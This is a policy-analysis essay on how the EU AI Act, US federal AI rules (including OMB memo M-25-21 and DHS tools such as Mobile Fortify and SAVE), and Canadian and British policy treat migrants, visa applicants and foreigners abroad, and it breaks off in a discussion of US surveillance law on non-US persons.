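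Since 2009 the British government has valued a ton of carbon by what it costs to meet the country's emissions targets, not by the damage the ton does, so analysts no longer have to decide whose damage to include. A regulator could treat AI the same way by setting a maximum acceptable chance of a serious accident and looking for the cheapest way to stay below it. But whoever set that maximum would still have to decide whether accidents that mostly hurt people abroad were as serious as accidents at home.

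### What officials counted for AI rules

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The Act also binds foreign suppliers, so a firm in Lagos faces these costs just as a firm in Lyon does. The impact assessment listed reduced risks to safety and fundamental rights as a benefit but gave this no money value. The sum of benefits therefore left out these gains for both Europeans and people abroad. Officials may still have considered foreigners when they weighed the options, but because the benefits were not priced, it is impossible to work out how much weight foreigners received.

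California's privacy regulator did put figures on both costs and benefits. Its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits took effect in January 2026. State law requires an economic assessment of any regulation this costly. The assessment must cover mostly effects on California, such as jobs and investment in the state, the position of its businesses, and the health, safety and welfare of its residents, but an agency may add other benefits it identifies. Before narrowing the draft, the regulator estimated that the rules would cost Californian businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The main benefit it valued in dollars was a reduction in losses from cybercrime.

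A company in San Francisco that improves its security after an audit may also protect the records of patients in Lima. California's law does not require the assessment to include the value of that protection to the patients, and the privacy statute behind the rules gives rights only to California residents.

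## Migrants, asylum seekers and visa applicants under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers migrants and asylum seekers in the Union as it covers citizens, but it relaxes several rules for border and immigration authorities. Most of its protections for migrants do not yet apply.

### Four types of border system

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) sorts the systems used at European borders into four types: biometric identity checks, risk scoring, border monitoring, and experimental lie and emotion detection. Some use machine learning and others fairly simple software. Often the computer only advises an officer, who makes the decision.

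Airport e-gates check that a passport is genuine, compare the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on its chip, and look up whether the traveller may enter. If the comparison fails, an officer takes over. The Entry/Exit System, a new EU database, also requires non-EU nationals to give facial scans and fingerprints when they cross the external border. Countries have struggled to run it. Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that nine member states could postpone full checks after the formal grace period ended in September 2026.

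Yang and colleagues quote US government tests on visa photographs in which face recognition software most often mistook two different people for the same person when they were West African, East African or East Asian, and least often when they were Eastern European. The consequences of such an error depend on the task. At an e-gate, it can help an impostor travel on someone else's passport. When an authority checks a traveller's face against a watchlist, the error can make an innocent person a suspect, and it becomes more likely as the list gets longer.

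Some risk scoring applies to both EU citizens and foreigners. Airlines send booking data to a unit in each member state, which screens passengers against profiles and watchlists. Other scoring applies only to foreigners. Since 2015 the Dutch foreign ministry has computed risk scores for short-stay visa applicants from variables such as nationality, gender and age. Officials investigate applicants with high scores, which can delay a decision by months. According to Yang and colleagues, relatives of Dutch citizens from Morocco and Suriname have had difficulty getting visas.

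Border monitoring relies on planes, drones and software. Frontex, the EU's border agency, flew 1,000 missions in 2022 and streams video from its aircraft to specialists in Warsaw. Eurosur, the network through which Frontex and national authorities share information, includes tools that track vessels, detect unusual movements and predict where a vessel will be.

The best-known experiment with lie detection is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Its software checked 38 features for signs of deception, such as a blink of the left eye or a reddening face. Yang and colleagues found no lie or emotion detectors in regular use at EU borders.

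Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used AI software to estimate an asylum seeker's dialect from a recording of their speech, as a clue to where they come from. Jones and Lanneau (2025), in *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that the EU Asylum Agency was developing a similar tool.

### How ETIAS will screen a traveller

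The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned check on citizens of about sixty countries, including Brazil, Japan and the United States, who need no visa for short visits. The 2018 regulation that created it sets out each step. Suppose a 23-year-old waiter from Belém, in Brazil, wants to visit Lisbon.

An applicant fills in an online form with their name, nationality, passport details, address, education, occupation and the country where they will stay first, and answers questions about criminal convictions and time spent in war zones. Software compares the form with EU, Europol and Interpol records, and with a watchlist of people whom the authorities connect with terrorism or other serious crime.

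The software also applies the ETIAS screening rules, an algorithm that compares the waiter's details with risk indicators. Each indicator combines traits such as age range, sex, nationality, city of residence, level of education and type of job. A central unit at Frontex sets the indicators, using statistics on groups that overstay unusually often or that border guards often turn away. If young men from Belém with only a secondary education had a high rate of overstaying, those traits could form an indicator and the waiter would match it. The regulation allows indicators to use nationality, but forbids those based solely on age or sex and any that use information revealing race, ethnic origin, language or religion.

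If an application produces no match, ETIAS issues the authorisation automatically. If it does produce one, the central unit confirms the match and passes the file to the responsible country, whose officials normally have four days from the application to decide or ask for more information. They must assess the applicant individually and may not refuse him automatically because he matched an indicator. If refused, he can appeal in that country.

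The individual assessment is a real safeguard, but applicants who are flagged because of what other people did may find it hard to benefit from. They have no mistake to correct, and it is difficult to prove that they will go home. The ETIAS Regulation also allows a feedback loop, because the ETIAS Central Unit may use the system's own refusal rates when it sets risk indicators. If officials refuse many of the applicants that an indicator flags, those refusals can become evidence that the group is risky.

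ETIAS still has no launch date. In July, *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (Price, 2026) reported that it would start in 2027. In August, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) described the delay as indefinite. In October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System.

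### What the accuracy figures mean

Public evidence on how well these systems work is limited. In an early laboratory trial, the lie detector used in iBorderCtrl classified about three in four interviews correctly. The trial involved only about 30 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, and people playing a part may not behave like tired or frightened travellers. Yang and colleagues quote a review of research on facial expressions, which concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown.

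Even if the laboratory figure held at a real border, most of the people the system flagged as lying would be honest, because most travellers are. Suppose 20 of 2,000 travellers lie. A system that is right three times in four catches 15 of them. It also flags 495 of the 1,980 honest travellers, so 97 percent of the people it flags are telling the truth.

German officials have put the error rate of their dialect software at roughly 15 to 20 percent. If 2,000 asylum seekers say they are Syrian and 1,900 of them are, software with a 15 percent error rate would flag 285 truthful applicants and 85 of the 100 others as not Syrian, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

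The German office treats the result as one piece of evidence alongside the interview, so a contradiction need not lead to rejection, but it may cause an interviewer to doubt a truthful applicant. A newer model could be much more accurate, but an applicant's lawyer would still need to know the error rate for the client's dialect, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group of speakers.

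### The high-risk list for migration

Point 7 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, has four entries for migration, asylum and border control. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, they cover:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- systems that assess whether a person who has entered or intends to enter poses a security, health or irregular migration risk;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
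- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks on travel documents.

If they count as AI, iBorderCtrl, the Dutch visa scores, the German dialect software and a drone system that picks out people on a beach would each fall under one of these entries. The resulting duties could help foreigners a good deal. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom a system will be used, so a supplier of dialect software would need recordings of speakers from the right regions. Providers must look for biases, especially where a system's output influences its later input, as it could in ETIAS. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must also tell visa applicants and asylum seekers when they use a system to help decide their cases.

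Annex III does not cover all border software. An e-gate that only confirms travellers are who they claim to be is mostly exempt, because the annex excludes both this kind of biometric check and the verification of travel documents. Forecasts of how many people will arrive next month are probably outside it too, because its entries concern individuals. Vessel tracking is harder to classify, since a government could argue that the software detects boats and not the people in them.

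It is unclear whether the ETIAS screening rules are AI. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. If Frontex staff choose every indicator by hand from a table of statistics, a lawyer could argue that the Act does not apply. That argument would be much weaker if machine learning found the indicators, though a traveller would receive the same flag in both cases. If the rules do count as AI, their provider cannot claim that they pose no significant risk, because the ETIAS regulation describes them as profiling.

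### What the bans leave out

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI, but several of these bans do not extend to border control. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so the Act does not stop border guards from using it on newly arrived migrants, including children. Yang and colleagues report that many critics wanted legislators to ban emotion detectors and AI polygraphs. Legislators instead classified polygraphs as high-risk, and only where another law permits their use, so the Act itself does not authorise any government to use them.

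Since August 2026, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system has had to tell people when they are exposed to it. The duty does not apply where the law permits the system to be used to detect or prevent crime. A border force that said it was looking for people smugglers might rely on that exception.

The ban on real-time face recognition applies only to law enforcement in places open to the public, and the preamble excludes border control areas from such places. Away from the border, the ban can give overstayers less protection in countries that treat overstaying more leniently. Where staying without a permit is a crime, police who scan a crowd to find overstayers are enforcing criminal law, and the scan would be illegal because the ban's exceptions do not include that offence. Where overstaying is only an administrative matter, immigration officers who do the same thing are arguably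 not engaged in law enforcement, so the ban would not stop them. The scan would still be a high-risk use, and data protection law would also restrict it.

Article 5 also bans predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but it does not mention predicting visa overstays this way.

The Act does not prohibit forecasts of migrants' movements either. The same forecast could help a government prepare beds and rescue ships, or help it stop people before they reach a place where they can ask for asylum. Banning the software would prevent both uses, so a law aimed only at the second would have to cover what coastguards do with the forecasts.

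### The two-person check and the hidden register

When a system identifies someone remotely by comparing their face or other biometric data with a database, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it treats the check as disproportionate. The exception has a practical basis, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but a second officer could confirm the match by video from another post. Article 14 would also let a government drop the check when a match leads to detention or a refusal of entry, the cases where a wrong match matters most.

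Article 49 requires providers and public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database that will be mostly public. A provider's entry normally includes a basic description of the data and logic the system uses, along with its instructions for use, which must state its accuracy. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can open. Providers' entries there leave out the data, logic and instructions, and authorities' entries omit the summary of their fundamental rights assessment. If a government ran another pilot like iBorderCtrl under the Act's rules for real-world testing, the pilot's entry would omit the summary of the test plan.

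The Ghanaian nurse in Hamburg will be able to look up the software that ranks her job application and read how accurate its maker says it is. She could not look up software that an EU ministry used to assess her visa application. The ministry would have to tell her it was using such a system, and she might obtain an explanation under Article 86, but she could not compare her case with anyone else's.

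### The 2026 amendment

On 24 July 2026, nine days before the Act's high-risk duties for migration were due to start, the European Union published an amendment postponing them to 2 December 2027. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, argues that the delay rewards providers for releasing systems early, because a system already in use on the new date may escape the high-risk duties until someone changes it substantially. The argument is weaker for migration than for private uses, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

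The amendment also changed the registration rules for providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring them to register such decisions. Legislators kept the requirement but, according to EDRi, removed the provider's reasons and the countries where the system is on sale from the mandatory public entry. For migration systems, removing the reasons changes little, because the Act never required them in the restricted section, where those systems are registered. Even a supervisor with access to that section must ask the provider for its documentation to learn why it considers its visa software not high-risk.

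Public authorities must still carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, but they can now refer to their data protection assessments where those already meet a requirement. EDRi worries that some authorities will skip the wider assessment. A data protection assessment may concentrate on who can read an applicant's file and overlook whether the system's scores delay applicants from some countries more than others. The amended article does not lower the standard, but its effect will depend largely on how closely supervisors read the assessments, and the public will not see even a summary of those for border systems.

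Another change allows deployers as well as providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An immigration ministry could then test whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, which is hard to do without knowing applicants' ethnicity, but the amendment does not require it to. EDRi opposes the change because it brings more sensitive data into AI systems.

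### The longer transition for EU databases

Article 111 sets a separate timetable for AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, migration and justice. Annex X lists the laws behind them, which include those on ETIAS, the Entry/Exit System, the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the fingerprint database for asylum seekers. Components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The amendment moved the general deadline for migration systems but left these two dates in place, so the rules for ETIAS would depend on when its software enters service:

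| AI component of ETIAS enters service | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| 2 August to 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| 2 December 2027 or later | The start |

Officials therefore have a reason to put the software into service before August 2027, or to argue that a contractor had already supplied it for first use by then. The Dutch visa scoring system falls under the general rule for public authorities. If it counts as AI and the ministry still uses it, the ministry has until August 2030 to comply, fifteen years after introducing it.

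The bans in Article 5 already apply to the databases, so Jones and Lanneau, writing before the amendment, went slightly too far in calling them totally exempt until 2030. Still, a traveller whom ETIAS refused in 2028 might have no assurance that anyone had tested the system for bias to the Act's standards, although they could appeal.

### Arguments over the exceptions

When the Act passed in 2024, campaigners for migrants' rights said it created a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and security agencies. Jones and Lanneau make a similar case and trace some of the exceptions to police lobbying. According to a document they obtained, the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, brought about important changes to the governments' negotiating position, including on remote biometrics and mandatory publication of police systems.

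The "parallel" label fits some parts of the Act better than others. Once the duties apply, a supplier of visa software must meet the same standards for data, risk management and documentation as a supplier of recruitment software. The largest differences are in what outsiders can find out and how soon the duties begin. These differences matter more for foreigners than they would for citizens, because a visa applicant has no member of parliament to ask questions for them and must rely on journalists and campaign groups.

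Governments can defend the secrecy on security grounds. If smugglers knew the ETIAS indicators, they could tell clients which occupation to put on the form. This is a good reason to keep the indicators secret, but a poor reason to hide a system's name, supplier and purpose, especially since ministries must tell applicants when they use such a system. It also does not explain why the restricted section leaves out the summary of the impact assessment, since the public cannot open that section.

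Another defence is that other laws already protect these people. Applicants can appeal against a visa refusal, EU asylum law requires an individual examination of each claim, and data protection law covers them too. Courts can enforce such rights strictly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning AI for the risk screening of airline passengers, partly because people might never learn why a program had flagged them and so could not challenge the result effectively.

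But these rights mostly help people who have received a decision. A Moroccan grandmother who has waited four months because of a risk score has no refusal to appeal. Even an applicant who sees her own file cannot tell from it whether the software treats Moroccans worse than others, because that pattern appears only across thousands of files. The AI Act's duties on data and testing are meant to find such patterns, so existing law does not fully replace them.

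Governments also want faster and more consistent decisions. iBorderCtrl's developers promised to speed up border crossings and make them more secure. Human officers are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that some use ethnic profiling, and EU countries accept very different shares of asylum seekers from the same place. Software could apply one standard to everyone, and automatic approval would spare most ETIAS applicants a wait. However, software trained on past decisions can reproduce the officers' prejudices in every case.

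The fair comparison is between officers who use the software and officers who do not. For visas, a ministry could count how many of the people it admitted later overstayed, but this would not show how many of the people it refused would have gone home on time. To find out, it could admit a random sample of the applicants whom its software had marked as likely to overstay, and count how many left on time.

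## Non-citizens and AI in United States immigration enforcement

US immigration officials use AI to assess applicants, identify people in the street and find addresses for arrests. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU AI Act, so the main safeguards are a White House memo to federal agencies and older laws on government records. The memo covers both foreigners and citizens, but agencies can avoid its requirements in several ways, and the main law on records excludes most non-citizens.

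### What M-25-21 requires

In April 2025, OMB director Vought issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a Biden-era memo. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the new memo kept the requirements for testing, impact assessment and monitoring but dropped some uses from the list of sensitive ones.

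Those requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, privacy, safety or access to public services. The definition refers to "an individual" and does not mention citizenship. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, face recognition by law enforcement, and translation that directly informs an official decision. On paper, then, a student in Lagos who applies for a US visa has the same protection from a faulty risk score as an American crime suspect.

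Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment that covers data quality and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep people in charge of it and take feedback from the public. It must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

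These duties have several exceptions. An official can decide in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact does not qualify as high-impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must renew the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

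Agencies must normally publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skips an impact assessment, OMB can object but a migrant cannot sue to enforce the memo.

### What the Department of Homeland Security disclosed

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DHS, like other agencies, must publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, had 238 entries. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 in law enforcement, 35 of them high-impact. ICE reported 51 uses of all kinds, almost twice as many as the year before.

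Of its active AI uses, DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Officials had to presume that another 46 were high-impact, but decided that they were not. That decision exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that the memo's practices might have covered.

One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces address data and that this data is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. This is a plausible reading if an officer has already decided whom to arrest and only needs to know where the person lives. But the memo's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and the address determines where officers go, so an outdated one could send them to a stranger's home.

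DHS updated the inventory in July, months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard entries for its more than 50 high-impact uses, but that some other entries had become shorter. CBP stopped classing an identity tool for travellers as high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its description of the safeguards. ICE moved its licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, where most of the requirements do not apply, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025.

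The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. A mistranslated answer can make a truthful person seem to contradict themselves, so interviewees would have had good reason to know about the tool during that time.

Earlier inventories were less complete. Campaign groups sued for internal records, which showed that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler 2026) reports these figures and adds that CBP's internal and public counts have since converged. Some of the gap at ICE may come from different ways of counting, because one tool can have several uses. But counting methods are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the DHS inspector general separately found that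 the department had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system.

The same records cover a program at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, another part of DHS, that analyses the text of asylum applications and flags some for extra scrutiny. Applicants do not learn that the program has flagged them, and an interviewer needs special permission to raise its findings. An applicant whose lawyer has used similar wording for several clients may therefore face harder questions without knowing why.

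### Mobile Fortify

An agent using Mobile Fortify scans someone's face or fingerprints with a phone camera. The app compares the scan with government records and returns an identity and information about citizenship or immigration status. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported that the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology. DHS expects the app to help officers who have little information about the person in front of them, and its *AI Use Case Inventory* mentions victims as well as suspects.

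ICE and CBP began using the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, ICE deployed it while it was still in beta, and it relies on CBP systems such as the one that verifies travellers' faces. Photos taken on the street are usually worse than photos taken at an airport gate, where people stand still and look at a camera.

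DHS classed the app as high-impact, so nobody disputed that the memo's requirements applied. But the January inventory showed that ICE was still working on the impact assessment and a way to monitor the app for privacy violations. It had not set up a fail-safe to limit serious harm or a way for people to appeal. The memo calls for an assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies a year to put its practices in place, so agents could scan faces for eleven months before the deadline. Even if ICE completed every entry by July, it did so after more than a year of use.

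Suppose the app wrongly matches a Honduran cook in Chicago, who has a pending asylum claim, to a man with a deportation order. The cook has to prove that he is not that man, perhaps from a detention centre far from his papers and his lawyer. An American matched to the same man might also spend a frightening day in custody, but could end the matter by proving citizenship, because the government cannot lawfully deport a citizen. An appeal process would therefore matter more to the cook.

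### The Privacy Act and mixed systems

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies hold about them, and sue if an agency breaks the rules. The Act defines "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, so it gives other non-citizens none of these rights. Citizens' rights are also limited, because agencies can exempt many law enforcement records.

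Many DHS databases are "mixed systems" that hold records on both people covered by the Privacy Act of 1974 and people who are not. In 2007 DHS decided to treat all records in a mixed system alike. Non-citizens could ask to see their files and request corrections, but they could not sue, because only Congress could grant that right. The Association of Public Data Users' *Managing “Mixed Systems” of Records Under the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) reports that most agencies did the same because it was practical.

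In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to exclude people not covered by the Privacy Act from its protections, as far as the law allowed. President Biden reversed the order in 2021, and DHS restored its policy the following year. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. As a result, according to APDU, protection depends on which agency holds the file, and the public has no simple way to find out which programmes extend it.

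When an agency withdraws the policy, a non-citizen may be unable to find out that a file has the wrong date of entry or mixes up records of two people with the same name. This also hurts the officials who rely on the file, since the person it describes is often the most likely to notice a mistake. Such mistakes matter more when software like ICE's ImmigrationOS combines government records with commercial data to suggest whom officers should pursue.

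Excluding non-citizens also creates legal risks for the agency. An agency commits an offence if it keeps a system of records on people the Act covers without publishing a notice. If it publishes no notice because it believes a database contains only foreigners, it breaks the law as soon as one of them gets a green card. To avoid this, it would have to keep checking everyone's status, and there is no master list of citizens to check against.

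### Citizenship records and tax records

Two lawsuits in 2026 tested whether agencies can pass records to DHS. One concerned SAVE, a system Congress required in 1986 so that benefit offices could check the immigration status of non-citizens. States could also use it to check voters from 2005, but it generally had no records on people born as US citizens. In 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let state officials upload long lists of names. It could then search for almost anyone with a Social Security number, and many states ran their voter lists through it.

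In June a federal district judge struck down the rebuilt system. The opinion, Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, opens with the rights to privacy and to vote, which it says protect "Americans from government overreach". Internal DHS documents had called the change "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The Social Security data was also unreliable on citizenship, because people who become citizens do not have to report it until they need a new card or claim a benefit. As a result, states had cancelled some citizens' voter registrations.

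Because the judge set aside the whole rebuilt system, non-citizens in it would have benefited too. The plaintiffs could rely on the Privacy Act because the system also held records of citizens and permanent residents. The judge also relied on a confidentiality rule for Social Security numbers, which applies regardless of citizenship.

The government appealed, and on 4 September an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026). A 1996 immigration statute bars officials from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority thought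 this statute probably overrides both the Privacy Act and the Social Security rule. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the statute restrains officials, but the restriction here came from other laws. DHS can use the rebuilt system while the appeal continues.

The other lawsuit concerned tax records. Many people without legal status work and file tax returns, using a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Federal law keeps returns confidential regardless of the taxpayer's nationality, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to interpret these exceptions as not covering requests for only an address. In April 2025 it agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation for remaining in the country after a deportation order.

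Four organisations that work with immigrants asked the courts to block the agreement. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026). The court accepted that one group could sue, because some of its members had deportation orders and risked being found through their tax filings. But it held that the law plainly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. It did not decide whether the agencies had acted lawfully after they signed the agreement.

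One court case concerned ICE's request to the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The law requires the requesting agency to provide the taxpayer's address, presumably so that it cannot use tax records simply to find people. But the IRS's matching procedure required only a number in the form of a postal code, and some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The law also limits disclosure to officials who are personally and directly engaged in the investigation, but one ICE employee received all the results.

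On 8 September the D.C. Circuit upheld an order against further disclosures of this kind. A court in Massachusetts had separately barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses they already had, and the government appealed against that order too.

Citizenship does not explain these results. The citizens who challenged SAVE won in June, but the system is available again. Meanwhile, an order protects taxpayers whom ICE wants to deport. The tax law helped the taxpayers because it protects people as taxpayers and sets precise conditions for disclosure. The government might argue that the 1996 statute also overrides tax confidentiality, but it would first have to persuade a court that a home address is information about someone's immigration status.

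### Do the tools spread to citizens?

Mackler argues that governments develop surveillance first where legal protection is weakest, among non-citizens, and then extend it to everyone. Mackler's main precedent is the period after the September 2001 attacks, when agencies built watchlists and biometric databases that now affect millions of Americans.

SAVE is the best recent evidence that systems built to check non-citizens can end up affecting citizens. DHS turned it into a system that can look up most Americans, and officials ran tens of millions of voter records through it before the Supreme Court's June ruling, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). SAVE flagged some eligible voters by mistake. The Court also relied on an immigration statute to set aside limits that Congress had written to protect citizens' records.

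Face recognition offers weaker support. Agents often cannot know whether someone is a citizen until they scan them, so Mobile Fortify has probably been used on citizens from the start. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* also lists an app that CBP provided to state and local police in November 2025. This gave the technology to officers who mostly deal with citizens, but it does not show that they used it outside immigration work.

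Other tools did not spread from non-citizens to citizens, or were used on citizens first. From 2019 ICE used an algorithm called the Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending. It treated close supervision as a sign of risk, so a high score could lead to closer supervision and then to another high score. ICE retired it in 2026, and there is no sign that it was ever used on citizens. American courts had used risk scores for defendants, most of them citizens, long before ICE did. Police forces had used Clearview AI's face recognition before ICE signed its 2025 contract with the company.

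On this evidence, immigration is one of several places where surveillance tools begin. The risk that a tool will spread to citizens seems highest when a system holds data on both citizens and non-citizens, as SAVE now does, and lowest when the tool has no use on citizens, as with visa scoring. This risk gives voters a selfish reason to object to some immigration tools, but not to a visa score that could never apply to them, which limits the argument for anyone concerned with foreigners themselves.

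### The case for wide discretion

The government can reply that the law has good reason to treat citizens and foreigners differently. A citizen has a right to enter and remain in the country, while most foreigners need permission. Congress and the president decide whom to admit partly on grounds of security and foreign policy, which judges are poorly placed to assess. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), observing that Congress regularly makes immigration rules "that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens". In 2018 it upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries after only a light review of the reasons. Courts generally do not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa.

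Software also has a practical advantage, since it can find a record in seconds and officers have far more cases than they can study closely. In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Sauer, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, defended SAVE by noting that the old version needed an immigration number that state officials often did not have. The new version processed more than a million requests a day. Sauer also stressed that SAVE never declares anyone a non-citizen and sends unclear cases to an analyst, after which the state asks the person for proof.

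These arguments justify wide discretion over whom to admit, but not mistakes about who someone is. A government that wants to deport a particular man gains nothing by arresting the cook in Chicago instead. Testing a face recognition app before using it and providing a quick way to correct false matches do not limit the government's choice of whom to deport.

Discretion is also easier to defend at the border than inside the country. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive any "person" of liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that this protects people in the United States unlawfully. The student in Lagos has much less protection. How far the Constitution limits surveillance of people abroad is a separate question.

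The government's need for speed is a better argument for waiving a requirement than for giving no explanation. M-25-21 lets an agency waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct its work, as long as it records the reason. CBP deleted its safeguard entries without explanation, so readers could not tell whether it had a good reason.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's federal government also regulates its own use of AI through an internal policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which departments have had to follow since 2020. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including decisions about foreigners abroad. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

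Canada's immigration ministry uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The software can find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility criteria, but only officers can refuse an application. If the student in Lagos applied to visit Canada, she could read the published assessment of the software, and if an officer refused her, she could ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision. She normally could not challenge a US visa refusal in court.

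Canada's policy also depends on definitions. Officers have used the program Chinook to view and process many visa applications at once, and immigration lawyers argued that this bulk processing encouraged hasty refusals. The ministry did not assess Chinook under the directive because, it has maintained, the program does not make or recommend decisions. DHS reasoned in much the same way about ELITE.

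In Britain, the Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases enforcement officials should take up. Records that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicated that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. This makes it easier for a busy official to agree with the tool, even though a person formally decides.

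British data protection law applies regardless of nationality, so a migrant can ask to see the data behind such a recommendation. But the Home Office can restrict that right where using it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Campaigners challenged this exemption, and courts found it unlawful in 2021 and again in 2023 because it lacked adequate safeguards. The government had to rewrite it both times.

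## AI surveillance of people abroad by intelligence and military agencies

Another country's intelligence service has collected the emails of the engineer in Amman, who isn't trying to enter that country or stay in it, and a language model has flagged them. The engineer's protections depend largely on which country's service it is. The United States gives people abroad some safeguards, which a president could withdraw. Courts in Germany and Strasbourg have held that European agencies must also respect the privacy rights of people abroad, at least in some kinds of surveillance.

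### US persons and everyone else

American surveillance law distinguishes "US persons" from everyone else. US persons are mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they are, along with most American companies. The engineer is not a US person, and neither is a Jordanian student in Boston on a temporary visa.

The distinction has a constitutional basis in the Fourth Amendment, which protects "the people" from unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to American drug agents' search of a suspected smuggler's homes in Mexico. The European Court of Human Rights summarized the reasoning in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), a judgment on British surveillance. According to that summary, the Supreme Court reasoned that the amendment protects the people of the United States from their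 own government and does not restrain that government's actions against foreigners abroad.

A company in California might hold the engineer's emails, and American officials could collect them there without leaving the country. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), which concerned this kind of collection, a federal appeals court reasoned that a foreigner abroad has no Fourth Amendment interest in the messages, even when the interception equipment is on American soil. The court said that when an agency collects a message roughly as someone sends it, the interception occurs where the person using the phone or email account is.

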